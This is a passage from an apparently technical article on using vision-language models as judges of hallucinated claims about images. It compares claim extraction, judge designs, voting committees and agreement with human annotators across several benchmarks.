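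Two of their examples, which use older data from Li and colleagues, show what happens without an omission rule. One answer about three baseball players was split into six claims. Two were labelled non-factual, one that each player holds a bat and the other that the scene captures "camaraderie and teamwork". Omitting the second would cut the error rate from two in six to one in five. In the other example, about a pizza, the claim of a "cozy and inviting atmosphere" was labelled factual, though it is as interpretive as the claim about camaraderie.

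Atabuzzaman and colleagues had one person review 372 claims from their newer data, and that person agreed with the labelling model on 86% of them. This supports the labels, but a reviewer who sees only the extracted claims cannot notice what the extraction left out.

### Does splitting make the verdict more accurate?

A short claim should be easier to check than a long one, so splitting might also improve the judge's accuracy. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, tested this on SNLI-VE, the dataset of photos and sentences described in the previous section. A language model split each sentence into as few facts as possible, using only what the sentence stated. Two VLMs with about 8 billion parameters each then judged the sentences in four ways:

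- Whole statement: the prompt asks the model to look at the image, evaluate the statement and choose entailment, neutral or contradiction.
- Facts together: the prompt lists the facts and explains that they are connected parts of one statement. The model gives one final label.
- Own split: the model receives the whole statement, splits it and labels the parts, all in one reply.
- Facts alone: the model judges each fact in a separate call, without seeing the others.

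For the last method, a program combines the labels. It labels the statement a contradiction if any fact is contradicted, an entailment if every fact is entailed, and neutral otherwise. Some prompts for the other two splitting methods give the model the same rule.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole statement | 75.4% |
| Facts together | 75.7% |
| Own split | 76.5% |
| Facts alone | About 74% |

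Judging facts alone corrected 468 of the errors made when judging whole statements but introduced 644 new ones, a net loss of about one percentage point. The other two splitting methods gained at most 1.1 points. These differences are hard to interpret because about three in ten of the dataset's neutral labels are wrong. Splitting could also help only a little, since 64% of the sentences contained only one fact.

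The paper's best result, 80.3%, came from a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the right answer from twelve VLM predictions. Most of that gain seems to come from the training. On validation data, the classifier reached 78.8% with four whole-statement predictions, 79.4% with four predictions based on split facts and 80.1% with all twelve.

Separate verdicts do badly partly because the combining rule compounds their errors. If a judge correctly confirms each true fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will confirm all three facts in a true statement only 73% of the time. Splitting a statement can also lose the connection between its facts. Suppose one of the kitchen mugs is blue and the other is white with a chip. "The blue mug is chipped" is false, but "There is a blue mug" and "A mug is chipped" are both true. A judge can avoid this if it is given the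 surrounding text. VNLI-Critique, for example, judges each sentence with its paragraph as context.

Research on text suggests the same. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested three splitting methods on claims from Wikipedia. The best method raised a weak checking model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) from 54.8% to 56.9%, but splitting lowered a stronger model's from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label, but can do harm when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy.

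Besides improving accuracy, splitting a long answer into claims shows a developer which detail is wrong and provides the counts for a hallucination rate, neither of which is possible with a single verdict on the whole answer.

### How splitting fails

Most measurements of extraction errors come from text. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using a language model to check the results. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 passages that found problems in 11. Vethiappan and colleagues checked 100 of their own split sentences by hand.

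| Failure | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reference | "It is red", without naming the kettle | 2 of 120 passages (*VetScore*) |
| Compound claim | "The kettle is red and there are three mugs" | 3 of 120 passages (*VetScore*) |
| Changed meaning | Three mugs "on the table" become three mugs "on the stove" | 5 of 120 passages (*VetScore*) |
| Omitted claim | The number of mugs disappears | 4 of 100 sentences (Vethiappan and colleagues); 8% to 44% of checkable details (Metropolitansky and Larson) |
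| Invented claim | "The kettle is boiling" | 2 of 100 sentences (Vethiappan and colleagues); 2% of facts (Jing and colleagues); 1% to 11% of claims (Metropolitansky and Larson) |

If a claim is invented during extraction, the answering model is judged on something it never wrote. Omitting a claim can raise or lower the rate, because the missing claim may be an error or a correct detail. The pizza answer mentioned meat, a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle, but none of these appeared in the six claims extracted from it. Duplicates also distort the rate. For FAITHSCORE, ChatGPT extracted "There are two suitcases" twice from a sentence about two black suitcases, so a mistake in the number of suitcases would have been counted twice.

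Omissions are hard to reduce without including more uncheckable claims. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, the method that captured the most checkable details (92%) excluded only 20% of the uncheckable ones. The most selective method excluded 97% but captured only 56% of the checkable details. Their own method, Claimify, did well on both, capturing 88% of the checkable details and excluding 89% of the uncheckable ones. It skips any sentence whose meaning it cannot determine from the context, which avoids misreadings but leaves those sentences unchecked.

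How much faulty splits affect the results depends on the splitting method. When the *VetScore* team corrected them by hand, scores changed by an average of only 0.07 for the affected passages and 0.006 across all 120. Hu and colleagues found a much larger effect with a method that splits text very finely. After a language model reviewed and revised the splits, balanced accuracy on one set of chatbot answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

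*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text does not support. In its tests, this removed an average of 1.2 claims out of 43.5. The filter catches invented claims but not omissions. Finding those requires checking whether each detail in the answer appears in the list of claims.

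## How the judge reaches a label

After a model splits an answer into claims, the judge labels each one. Developers build this step in four main ways, which differ mostly in what the judge compares the claim with.

| Design | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The image and the claim | A VLM compares the two | A label, or a score for each label |
| Blind description | The image, then the claim | A VLM describes the image without seeing the claim, and a text model compares the claim with the description | A label |
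| Written reference | The claim and a description that people wrote | A program or language model looks for the claim in the description | Usually a match or no match |
| Committee | Whatever each member needs | Several judges decide separately, and a program combines their verdicts | A majority label or an average score |

### Asking the judge directly

The simplest design gives a VLM the image, the claim and a prompt such as this one:

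The judge compares a claim, such as "There are three mugs on the table", with the image. It describes the part of the image that bears on the claim, then gives one label. A claim is *grounded* if the image shows that it is true and *contradicted* if the image shows that it is false. A claim is also contradicted if it mentions an object that is missing from the image but would be visible if it were there. A claim is *unverifiable* if the image does not settle it, because the relevant part is hidden, out of frame or too small, or because the claim depends on outside knowledge.

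Small changes to the definitions can change the labels. The simplest prompt by Vethiappan and colleagues lists the three labels without defining them. Another of their prompts limits contradiction to images that clearly show "an incompatible alternative". Under that definition, a judge that sees a bare patch of kitchen table could decide that it does not contradict the claim that there is a teapot on the table, because a bare patch is not an alternative to a teapot. Tang and colleagues also let their judge answer "unknown" when it is merely unsure.

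The position of the label in the reply may also affect accuracy. A VLM writes from left to right, so evidence it writes after the label cannot change the label. Vethiappan and colleagues' longer prompt tells the model to identify the visible evidence first, but its reply format for whole sentences begins with the label. This prompt lowered the accuracy of InternVL3, an open VLM, from 75.2% to 72.3%. The versions for split sentences put the label last. They raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, another open VLM, from 71.6% to 74.5% when the facts were supplied and from 70.9% to 74.8% when the model split the sentences itself. The models and tasks also differed, so the label's position is only one possible explanation.

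### Replacing the choice with a score

A VLM calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program can therefore read off how likely each label is instead of waiting for the model to write one. Vethiappan and colleagues attach each label to the end of the prompt and add up the log probabilities of its tokens:

score(label) = Σ log p(token | image, prompt, earlier tokens of the label)

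A function called softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose the claim that there are three mugs gets 0.50 for grounded, 0.35 for contradicted and 0.15 for unverifiable. Choosing the most probable label would make the claim grounded. A developer who wants to catch more errors could instead label a claim contradicted whenever its probability of being contradicted reaches 0.30, which would include the mug claim. Lowering this threshold catches more contradicted claims but also flags more true ones. To choose it well, the developer needs claims that people have already labelled, and has to choose again after changing the judge or the prompt.

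Other judges return a single score for how well the image supports the claim. One threshold is enough to separate grounded claims from the rest. Three labels need two thresholds, for example grounded above 0.7, contradicted below 0.3 and unverifiable in between, and this works less well. The Earl Grey claim might score close to zero because nothing in the photograph supports it, and would be labelled contradicted. A middling score may only mean that the picture is hard for the judge to read.

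Some evidence suggests that a judge's uncertainty is a poor guide to what the image leaves open. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open VLMs with people on 225 images, each paired with a sentence. How evenly a model spread its probability over the three labels correlated only weakly with how uncertain people were (median Spearman correlation 0.15).

The label with the highest score can also differ from the label that the same model writes. When Vethiappan and colleagues used their longer prompt to have InternVL3 split a sentence and then judge it, the highest-scoring label was right 36.5% of the time, barely better than guessing among three labels. With a simpler prompt, it was right 61.3% of the time. The longer prompt may have done worse partly because the program reads the scores straight after the prompt, before the model has split the sentence.

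### When the judge agrees too easily

Riedler and colleagues chose sentences that a photo's caption leaves open, many of which the photo itself settles. Five people labelled each one, and the majority label served as the reference. The models did well only when the sentence was true:

| Human majority label | Accuracy of the worst model | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (grounded) | 80.7% | 100% |
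| Neutral (unverifiable) | 42.0% | 84.0% |
| Contradiction (contradicted) | 3.8% | 41.8% |

Molmo2-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 61.8%, but recognised only 21.5% of the contradictions.

Vethiappan and colleagues found instead that neutral was the hardest label on SNLI-VE, a large dataset of photos and sentences. Its recall was 55.1% before they added their trained classifier, and the models rarely confused entailment with contradiction. Wrong neutral labels in the dataset explain some of this. Also, people wrote most of SNLI-VE's contradictions to be definitely false, whereas those in the smaller study are reasonable guesses from a caption that turn out to conflict with the photo. Hallucinated claims tend to be plausible too, so the smaller study is probably the better guide to how a judge will label them when asked directly. But it has only about 80 contradictions, and the leading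 commercial models may do much better than its largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) describes GroundedVQA, a system that answers questions about a video, cites a timestamp for each claim, and checks the claim against the cited frame. In the first version, the judge was a VLM with 2 billion parameters that received the frame and the claim and had to answer yes or no to whether the image supported the claim. It answered yes for all 40 claims, including one that the car in the video is blue, although the video is a cartoon about forest animals and has no car. Its explanations only restated the claims. Kumar attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the question suggests.

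*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* reports a similar failure. Given a black image in place of every photo, the model answered "contradiction" only about 1% of the time and described visual evidence that was not there.

Direct questions don't always fail this badly. The models that Vethiappan and colleagues tested were right about 75% of the time, while a judge that always agreed would have been right only about a third of the time, because only about a third of the sentences were true. Kumar's prompt was also unusually leading, because it allowed only yes or no and defined neither. But the errors in all three studies lean towards accepting the claim, so contradicted is the label a judge is most likely to miss.

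This design needs one VLM call per claim, and each call processes the image again unless the software can reuse the earlier processing. A larger judge of the same kind may perform only slightly better. On SNLI-VE's development set, Qwen3-VL scored 76.5% with 32 billion parameters and 74.5% with 8 billion. Another option is to train the judge on human labels, as with VNLI-Critique.

### Describing the image before seeing the claim

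In Kumar's second version, the VLM described the frame without seeing the claim, so that it couldn't simply agree. A language model with 3 billion parameters then decided whether the description supported the claim, but its decisions depended on the wording of the prompt. Under a strict prompt, it rejected all 40 claims, including one with "squirrel" where the description had "squirrel character". After Kumar told it to tolerate paraphrase, it accepted all 40.

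The third version kept the blind description but replaced the language model with a small classifier trained for natural language inference. The description serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, with any timestamp removed. If the description of the cited frame does not entail the claim, the program tries those of neighbouring frames. A claim passes only if one of the descriptions entails it, so a neutral result counts as a failure.

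Kumar wrote 12 questions about the cartoon. Five were ordinary factual questions, five had a false premise, such as asking what the dragon does when there is no dragon, and two asked about the beginning or end of the film. The system's answers contained 40 claims, which the classifier labelled as follows:

| Type of question | Claims | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
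| False premise | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Beginning or end | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier caught 11 of the 14 claims about false premises (79%) and rejected none of the factual ones. Kumar checked the other three by hand and found that they were true statements that avoided the question, so on that reading the classifier missed no fabrications. For example, when asked about a human character who doesn't exist, the system said that "the character" was peeking out from behind a rock.

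With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 runs from roughly 52% to 92%, and even that assumes the claims are independent, although they came from only five questions about one cartoon. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the 40 claims the classifier flagged. The figure in one table is 68%, but the breakdown above gives 12 claims, or 30%. Kumar expects a purpose-built classifier to beat a prompted language model whatever their sizes, but the experiment included only small models.

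Still, the split between neutral and contradiction has an explanation that doesn't depend on the sample. Descriptions mention what is in a picture and rarely what is missing. A VLM that describes a frame without a car won't write that there is no car. Its description is then unrelated to the claim about a blue car, and a claim is neutral when the premise is unrelated to it.

The same would happen in the kitchen example if the blind description mentioned a red kettle on a stove and some mugs on a table. The photo contradicts the claims of a teapot and of three mugs, but the judge couldn't tell that from the description, so it would label both unverifiable. It would label the claim of three mugs contradicted only if the description happened to give the number. The judge would also label a grounded claim unverifiable if the description omitted the detail, such as a chip in one mug.

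This design therefore handles the contradicted label worst. Kumar's classifier caught most fabrications only because neutral counted as a failure. If only contradictions had counted, it would have caught 4 of the 14 claims (29%). A developer could ask for a fuller description that includes counts and empty surfaces, but a question specific enough to settle every claim would start to reveal the claim.

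The design checks each claim quickly. On a laptop, a check took 0.58 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the description, while drafting an answer took 2.1 seconds. With about three claims per answer, checking roughly doubled the total time. For a still photo, one description can be used to check every claim in the answer.

### Checking against a written reference

Some benchmarks give the judge text that people wrote about the image instead of the image itself. That text may leave out too much, like the caption that didn't give the puppies' breed. Prabhu and colleagues give another example from an existing benchmark, in which a model said that a picture showed two adults and two children. The reference listed four people but not their ages. The judge, a language model, treated that omission as evidence against the ages, marked them false and gave the answer 1 out of 5.

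Prabhu and colleagues tried to solve this with a much fuller reference. Their benchmark, PROVE, uses 5,000 photos with human descriptions that average 136 words. A language model turned each description into a scene graph, which lists the objects in the picture with their attributes and relations. The graphs average about 41 facts each. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers from the graphs, and short programs to check each answer against its graph. After discarding pairs that failed this check or later quality filters, the team had about 10,600 questions.

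To score a VLM's answer, a language model breaks it into facts in the same format. The truthfulness score is:

truthfulness = facts with max(text match, image match) > 0.75 ÷ all facts in the answer

The text match measures how close a fact is in meaning to the most similar fact in the reference graph. The image match estimates whether the image itself supports the fact, using Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in a picture from a written description. A fact passes if either match succeeds. If the reference for the kitchen doesn't include the kettle's colour, "the kettle is red" can still pass on the image match.

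People rated the truthfulness of answers from four models, and PROVE's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with their ratings, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for three language models acting as judges. PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11%, mainly because of the image match. Without the image match, it underestimated truthfulness by 15%, and the correlation fell to 0.39. So even 136 words of careful description left out enough true details to distort the score. The twelve models in the benchmark scored between 82.2% and 87.3%, a range narrower than either error. Their ranking is therefore reliable only if the error is about the same for all of them.

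False details can also pass. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 said the grey bricks at the bottom of a wall were white, yet it scored 86.4% for truthfulness, close to its average of 87.3% over the whole benchmark. One possible reason is that the other facts in its answer were true, since there is a wall with bricks at the bottom. Another is that "white bricks" and "grey bricks" are similar in meaning, so a similarity threshold may not separate them.

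PROVE gives each fact only a pass or a fail, so it cannot separate contradicted facts from unverifiable ones. Adding a third label would not fully solve the problem, because a claim would be labeled unverifiable whenever the reference description didn't mention it, even if the photo shows whether it is true. "Unverifiable" is the least reliable label because it depends on what the writer of the description chose to include.

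A later method, *PoSh* (2025), also compares scene graphs but again uses a language model for the checking. It extracts one graph from the generated description and one from the human reference. The language model then looks for each graph's parts in the other text. Parts found only in the generated description count as mistakes, and parts found only in the reference count as omissions. *PoSh* uses a human reference partly because a metric without one may share components, and therefore failures, with the VLMs it tests.

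The main drawback is that people have to describe every image in detail before anyone can score an answer about it. That makes sense for a fixed benchmark, where many models answer questions about the same photos, but not for checking answers about photos that users upload.

### Letting several judges vote

If judges make different mistakes, combining the judges should cancel out some of those mistakes. The most detailed test of this comes from SHROOM-Visions, a competition in detecting VLM hallucinations in English, French, Italian and Chinese. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams took part. Their systems mark which characters of an answer are hallucinated, rather than labelling claims, and estimate a probability for each character. The reference probability is 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on whether one, two or three annotators marked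 the character, according to one team's entry, *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026).

Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, entered a committee of five judges. Four were fine-tuned versions of Gemma-4, Mistral-Small, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6, each trained on a different sample of the data. The fifth was a Gemma-4 given only examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. The five judges come from only three developers, although the team counts four model families by treating the two Qwen models as separate.

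Each judge marks the text it considers hallucinated and gives a confidence of about 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00. The program keeps a character only if at least two judges marked it, and calculates its probability as:

probability = sum of the confidences of the judges that marked it ÷ number of judges

Suppose three of the five judges mark the word "three" in "three mugs", with confidences of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33. The confidences add up to 2.00, and dividing by all five judges gives a probability of 0.40. Dividing by only the three judges that marked the word would give 0.67, but then a word that one judge marked could score as high as a word that all five marked.

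The committee beat the best single judge in every language on two measures. The first is the Spearman correlation between the characters' predicted and reference probabilities. The second is overlap, the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| Language | Correlation, best judge | Correlation, committee | Overlap, best judge | Overlap, committee |
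|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.434 | 0.459 | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| French | 0.456 | 0.483 | 0.412 | 0.432 |
| Italian | 0.495 | 0.536 | 0.442 | 0.476 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.541 | 0.475 | 0.494 |

The committee's gains over a single judge are modest but consistent. The best judge varies by language, so a developer who had to pick one in advance would usually have done worse than the committee. But on a third measure, which also requires the right type of error, the Qwen3-VL judge alone did slightly better than the committee in English.

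Requiring three votes instead of two lowered every score on the competition's hidden test data. Average correlation fell from 0.573 to 0.537. With two votes, the committee ranked first on both correlation measures in French, Italian and Chinese, and second in English.

The more judges marked a character, the more annotators tended to mark it too. An average of 0.11 of the three annotators marked each character that no judge marked, compared with 2.07 for each character that all five judges marked. But most of the text got no votes, so even the lower rate produces many marks. The published counts imply that about 45% of all the annotators' marks were on characters that no judge marked, and about 70% were on characters with fewer than two votes, which the committee leaves out. Many of these marks are disputable, since 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters had a mark from only one annotator.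 But a committee that requires agreement will still miss errors that only one member notices.

Voting helps less when the judges are similar. Vethiappan and colleagues combined twelve predictions from two VLMs, using different prompts and ways of splitting the sentence. The majority vote was right 76.9% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more often than the best single prediction, and it took twelve times as many calls. With the six predictions from Qwen3-VL alone, the vote did worse than the best single prediction. Averaging the scores of different judges also helped in HalDec-Bench.

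Voting does little to make the unverifiable label more accurate. Neutral remained the hardest label under every method Vethiappan and colleagues tried. SHROOM-Visions has no unverifiable label, because its annotators marked text that the image contradicts and text that it doesn't support without separating the two. Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators had marked some correct guesses about where a photo was taken, because the image alone could not confirm them.

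### Testing judges before they join the panel

Voting also depends on every judge being good enough to take part. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) required candidate judges to pass a test first. It studies AI agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots, and that can hallucinate a button or misread the screen. Experts, all co-authors of the paper, labelled cases using eight types of hallucination and a category for no serious hallucination. Because the types overlap, a case can have up to three accepted answers. The paper defines a judge's credibility as the share of cases in which it gives an accepted answer.

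The test is deliberately harder than the judge's actual task. To pass, a judge must name the type of error, but the final hallucination rate depends only on whether it finds one. The test also includes cases where the agent's action is correct but differs from the reference action given to the judge, such as pressing the system's back button instead of tapping the arrow on the screen. A judge that only compares the two actions will get these cases wrong.

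Jin and colleagues tested seven VLMs and chose three for the panel: Gemini-3 Flash (81.4% credibility), Seed-1.8 (68.8%) and Qwen3-VL Plus (60.0%). They weight each judge by its credibility when they combine the judges' rates for each type of hallucination. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.29, so the most credible judge counts for only about a third more than the least credible.

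The test itself has weaknesses. When several judges failed the same case, the experts looked at the judges' reasoning and, if they all agreed that it was reasonable, added the judges' answer to the accepted ones. This can correct human mistakes, but it also let the judges being tested influence the answer key. The results also depended on which expert had labelled the cases. Seed-1.8 scored 73.6% on one expert's cases and 52.5% on another's, while Gemini-3 Flash scored above 80% on both.

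Passing the test didn't make the judges agree. They estimated these hallucination rates for three agents:

| Agent | Gemini-3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 56.6% | 56.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 39.0% | 41.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 38.5% | 40.2% |

The judges' estimates of the hallucination rate are within three percentage points of each other for two of the agents, but differ by more than 15 for GUI-Owl. GUI-Owl hallucinates far more often than UI-TARS according to Gemini-3 Flash's estimates, but about equally often according to Seed-1.8's. A weighted average of GUI-Owl's three rates would be about 46%, which none of the judges reported. Jin and colleagues publish each judge's rate next to that judge's credibility, so readers can see the disagreement that an average would hide.

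## How closely judges agree with people

A judge can agree with people on most claims and still miss half of the errors. In the invented example below, people and a judge have each labelled 1,000 claims. The judge gets 95% of the grounded claims right, but only half of the unverifiable ones and half of the contradicted ones.

| Human reference label | Judge: grounded | Judge: unverifiable | Judge: contradicted | Total |
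|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 808 | 25 | 17 | 850 |
| Unverifiable | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| Contradicted | 35 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 863 | 65 | 72 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 808 + 25 + 50 = 883 claims, or 88%, and kappa is about 0.54. A program that called every claim grounded would reach 85%. Of the 100 claims that people labeled contradicted, the judge labels 35 grounded and 15 unverifiable. It labels 72 claims contradicted in total, and a developer who has this table can partly correct the undercount.

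Several studies also report precision and F1. Precision is the share of a judge's uses of a label that are right. The judge called 72 claims contradicted and was right about 50 of them, so its precision for that label is 69%. F1 combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.94 for grounded, 0.43 for unverifiable and 0.58 for contradicted. Macro-F1, the plain average of the three, is 0.65. The program that labels every claim grounded has a macro-F1 of only 0.31, so macro-F1 shows its weakness far more clearly than percent agreement does.

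These figures depend on the claims as well as the judge. If the same judge labeled equal numbers of grounded, unverifiable and contradicted claims, agreement would fall to 65% and kappa to 0.475, even with the same error rates for each type of claim. If a researcher merged the unverifiable and contradicted labels for the original 1,000 claims, agreement would rise to 90% and kappa to 0.61, although the judge's verdicts would be the same. Two published figures are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same labels on a similar mix of claims.

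### How often people agree with each other

Human disagreement limits how high any judge can score. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement on SHEEP, the dataset behind the SHROOM-Visions competition. SHEEP has 20,000 answers to questions about images, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five VLMs wrote 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 are human-written answers with a deliberate mistake. Most of these were translated from one of the four languages into the others and then corrected by hand.

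Three annotators read each answer and marked any text that the image did not support. They also classified each error as something invented, something described wrongly, misread text, a wrong count, or other. Half of the VLM answers were sampled at random. The team selected the other half using a judge model's predictions of the error type in each answer, to get a more even mix of error types.

| Question | Random VLM answers | VLM answers picked with a judge | Human-written answers |
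|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain a hallucination? | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Which type, over all answers? | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Which type, where all three annotators saw a hallucination? | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The version in the first row sets chance agreement at 50%, so an alpha of 0.41 means that pairs of annotators agreed, on average, on about 71% of the random answers. With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, that means all three agreed on about 56% of the answers and split two to one on the other 44%. An annotator picked at random would match the majority only about 85% of the time, even though their own vote counts towards it.

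People agreed less about where an error was. On the answers picked with a judge model, the text that two annotators marked overlapped by 42% on average, or 31% if they also had to choose the same error type. For example, one VLM was asked in French what the black sheep in a photo was doing, and it replied that the sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked an invention, but one marked the entire answer, another marked four short passages and the third marked two longer ones.

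Some of this disagreement comes from the images and questions, which Mickus and colleagues chose to provoke mistakes. Examples include animals with a missing leg and questions about things that are not in the image. Applying the guidelines also takes judgment. For a photo of an ordinary tropical beach, "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Many real photos fall between these two cases. The annotators also judged whole answers, some of them several paragraphs long, so disagreeing about one detail could lead them to different labels. People who label single claims probably agree more often.

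The ceiling also varies within the dataset. For the VLM answers, agreement on whether there was a hallucination ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, and from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL's answers to 0.50 for Gemma 3's. A ceiling measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

Human-written errors are easier to agree on, partly because the writers were told to include one kind of mistake per answer and make it discoverable from the image. They also seem easier for a judge to label: Gemma 3 27B labelled 66% of the human-written answers correctly, but only 46% to 57% of each VLM's answers. A judge's score on planted errors therefore probably overstates how well it labels VLM answers. Planted errors are still useful for choosing between judges. When Mickus and colleagues tested ten judges in four languages, scores on the human-written answers had a Pearson correlation of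 0.71 to 0.92 with scores on each VLM's answers.

### What the judge compares the claim with

In published results, judges range from nearly as good as people to little better than chance, and much of the difference comes from what the judge is given to work with. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied where errors occur in long captions. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covered medical images, and *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) covered charts from scientific papers. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) graded text, images, audio and video that models had produced on request, which is a different task from checking claims about a picture. The table compares these four studies with the Gemma 3 judge on SHEEP.

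| Study | Sample | Labels | Judge | What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 347 decisions | Supported, contradicted, missing | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | A caption and claims from a human description, but no image | Kappa 0.89, 0.90 and 0.92 |
| Yang and colleagues | About 700 cases | Hallucinated or not | Qwen3.5-27B | The image, the model's text and a reference text | 91.7%, kappa 0.83 |
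| Oamen and colleagues | 120 descriptions | Score from 0 to 100, and types of error | GPT-4o | The image, an expert description and a checklist | Spearman 0.58; recall for hallucinated content 7% |
| Patel and colleagues | 1,499 outputs | Correct or not | Gemini 3 Flash | The output, the request and a checklist | 70.8%, Scott's pi 0.41 |
| Mickus and colleagues | 9,200 random VLM answers | Five types of error, or none | Gemma 3 27B | The image, the question and the answer | 52% |

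Agreement is highest for judges that only compare texts. In the study of long captions, a language model first splits a person's detailed description of an image into claims. The judge then decides whether a VLM's caption supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim. The paper's authors labelled 347 of these decisions themselves, with a kappa of 0.94 between them, and even the smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other. All three judges did worst on contradicted claims, with an F1 of 0.87 to 0.90. The authors also agreed with each other least on those claims, at 0.92.

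This result shows that a language model can tell when two texts conflict, but a caption can be wrong without conflicting with the description. If a caption invents a cat that the description never mentions, the judge's list has no claim about a cat, so the invention does not count as a contradiction.

Hu and colleagues had two volunteers check some of the verdicts against the images. Of 150 claims the judge had called supported, the volunteers confirmed 142. Of 150 sentences it had called contradicted, 139 conflicted with the image, 8 were ambiguous, and 3 were true but conflicted with a mistaken description of the image. So when the judge gave a firm verdict, it was usually right about the image.

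That check measures precision, and a separate one partly shows what the method misses. The volunteers looked at about 100 sentences that matched nothing in the human descriptions, all from the last quarter of one model's captions. Of these, 88% were filler, 8% were correct details that the description had left out, and 4% were errors that the method had missed. After the team trained the model with the judge's verdicts as a reward, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

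In *ClinHallu*, the VLM under test describes a medical image, recalls the relevant medical knowledge and reasons to an answer. The judge compares each stage with a reference to decide whether it contains a hallucination. Two people with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the benchmark's 7,031 cases. On the visual stage, they agreed with each other 93.2% of the time (kappa 0.86), and the judge agreed with them 91.7% of the time (kappa 0.83).

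Agreement is similar to that in the invented example, but kappa is much higher because the labels are balanced. The 11 VLMs in the benchmark hallucinated at the visual stage in about half of the cases.

Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the reference texts. The judge then discarded any text that had the wrong format or did not support the known answer. A text with a wrong visual detail could still pass if the detail did not affect the answer. If the annotators relied on the same references, their agreement with the judge would not reveal these mistakes.

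The labels in *HALP*, the source of some hallucination rates in the first section, also come from comparing texts. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the VLM's answer, and decides whether the VLM's answer contains a hallucination. Two thirds of the 10,000 questions in *HALP* have a yes-or-no answer, which makes the comparison simple. Doing well on such questions would be weak evidence that a judge can check a paragraph of description.

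### When a reference does not help

In the study of scientific charts, the judge, GPT-4o, missed nearly all the hallucinated content even though it had both the image and an expert's description. It scored descriptions by four VLMs against a checklist of 11 to 15 features that a description should cover, such as axis labels and legend entries. Three people with graduate training in language technology scored the same 120 descriptions. Their scores had an alpha of 0.91 on the 39 descriptions that two people scored, so vague instructions don't explain the disagreement with GPT-4o.

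The table shows how many of the 120 descriptions people and the judge flagged for each of several kinds of error. Recall and precision are calculated from these counts.

| Error | People | Judge | Both | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error of accuracy | 90 | 118 | 90 | 100% | 76% |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 | 85% | 59% |
| Visual attribute given to the wrong element | 68 | 78 | 51 | 75% | 65% |
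| Missing visual features | 11 | 110 | 11 | 100% | 10% |
| Hallucinated content | 30 | 3 | 2 | 7% | 67% |

The judge and the people agreed on whether there was hallucinated content in 91 of the 120 descriptions, or 76%. A judge that never reported any would have agreed with the people on 75%. People found hallucinated content in only 30 descriptions, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall is wide, from about 2% to 21%, but even 21% is poor.

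The judge's perfect recall for errors of accuracy is no more impressive, because it flagged 118 of the 120 descriptions. The published F1 is 0.87, but flagging every description would have scored 0.86. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is only about 0.10.

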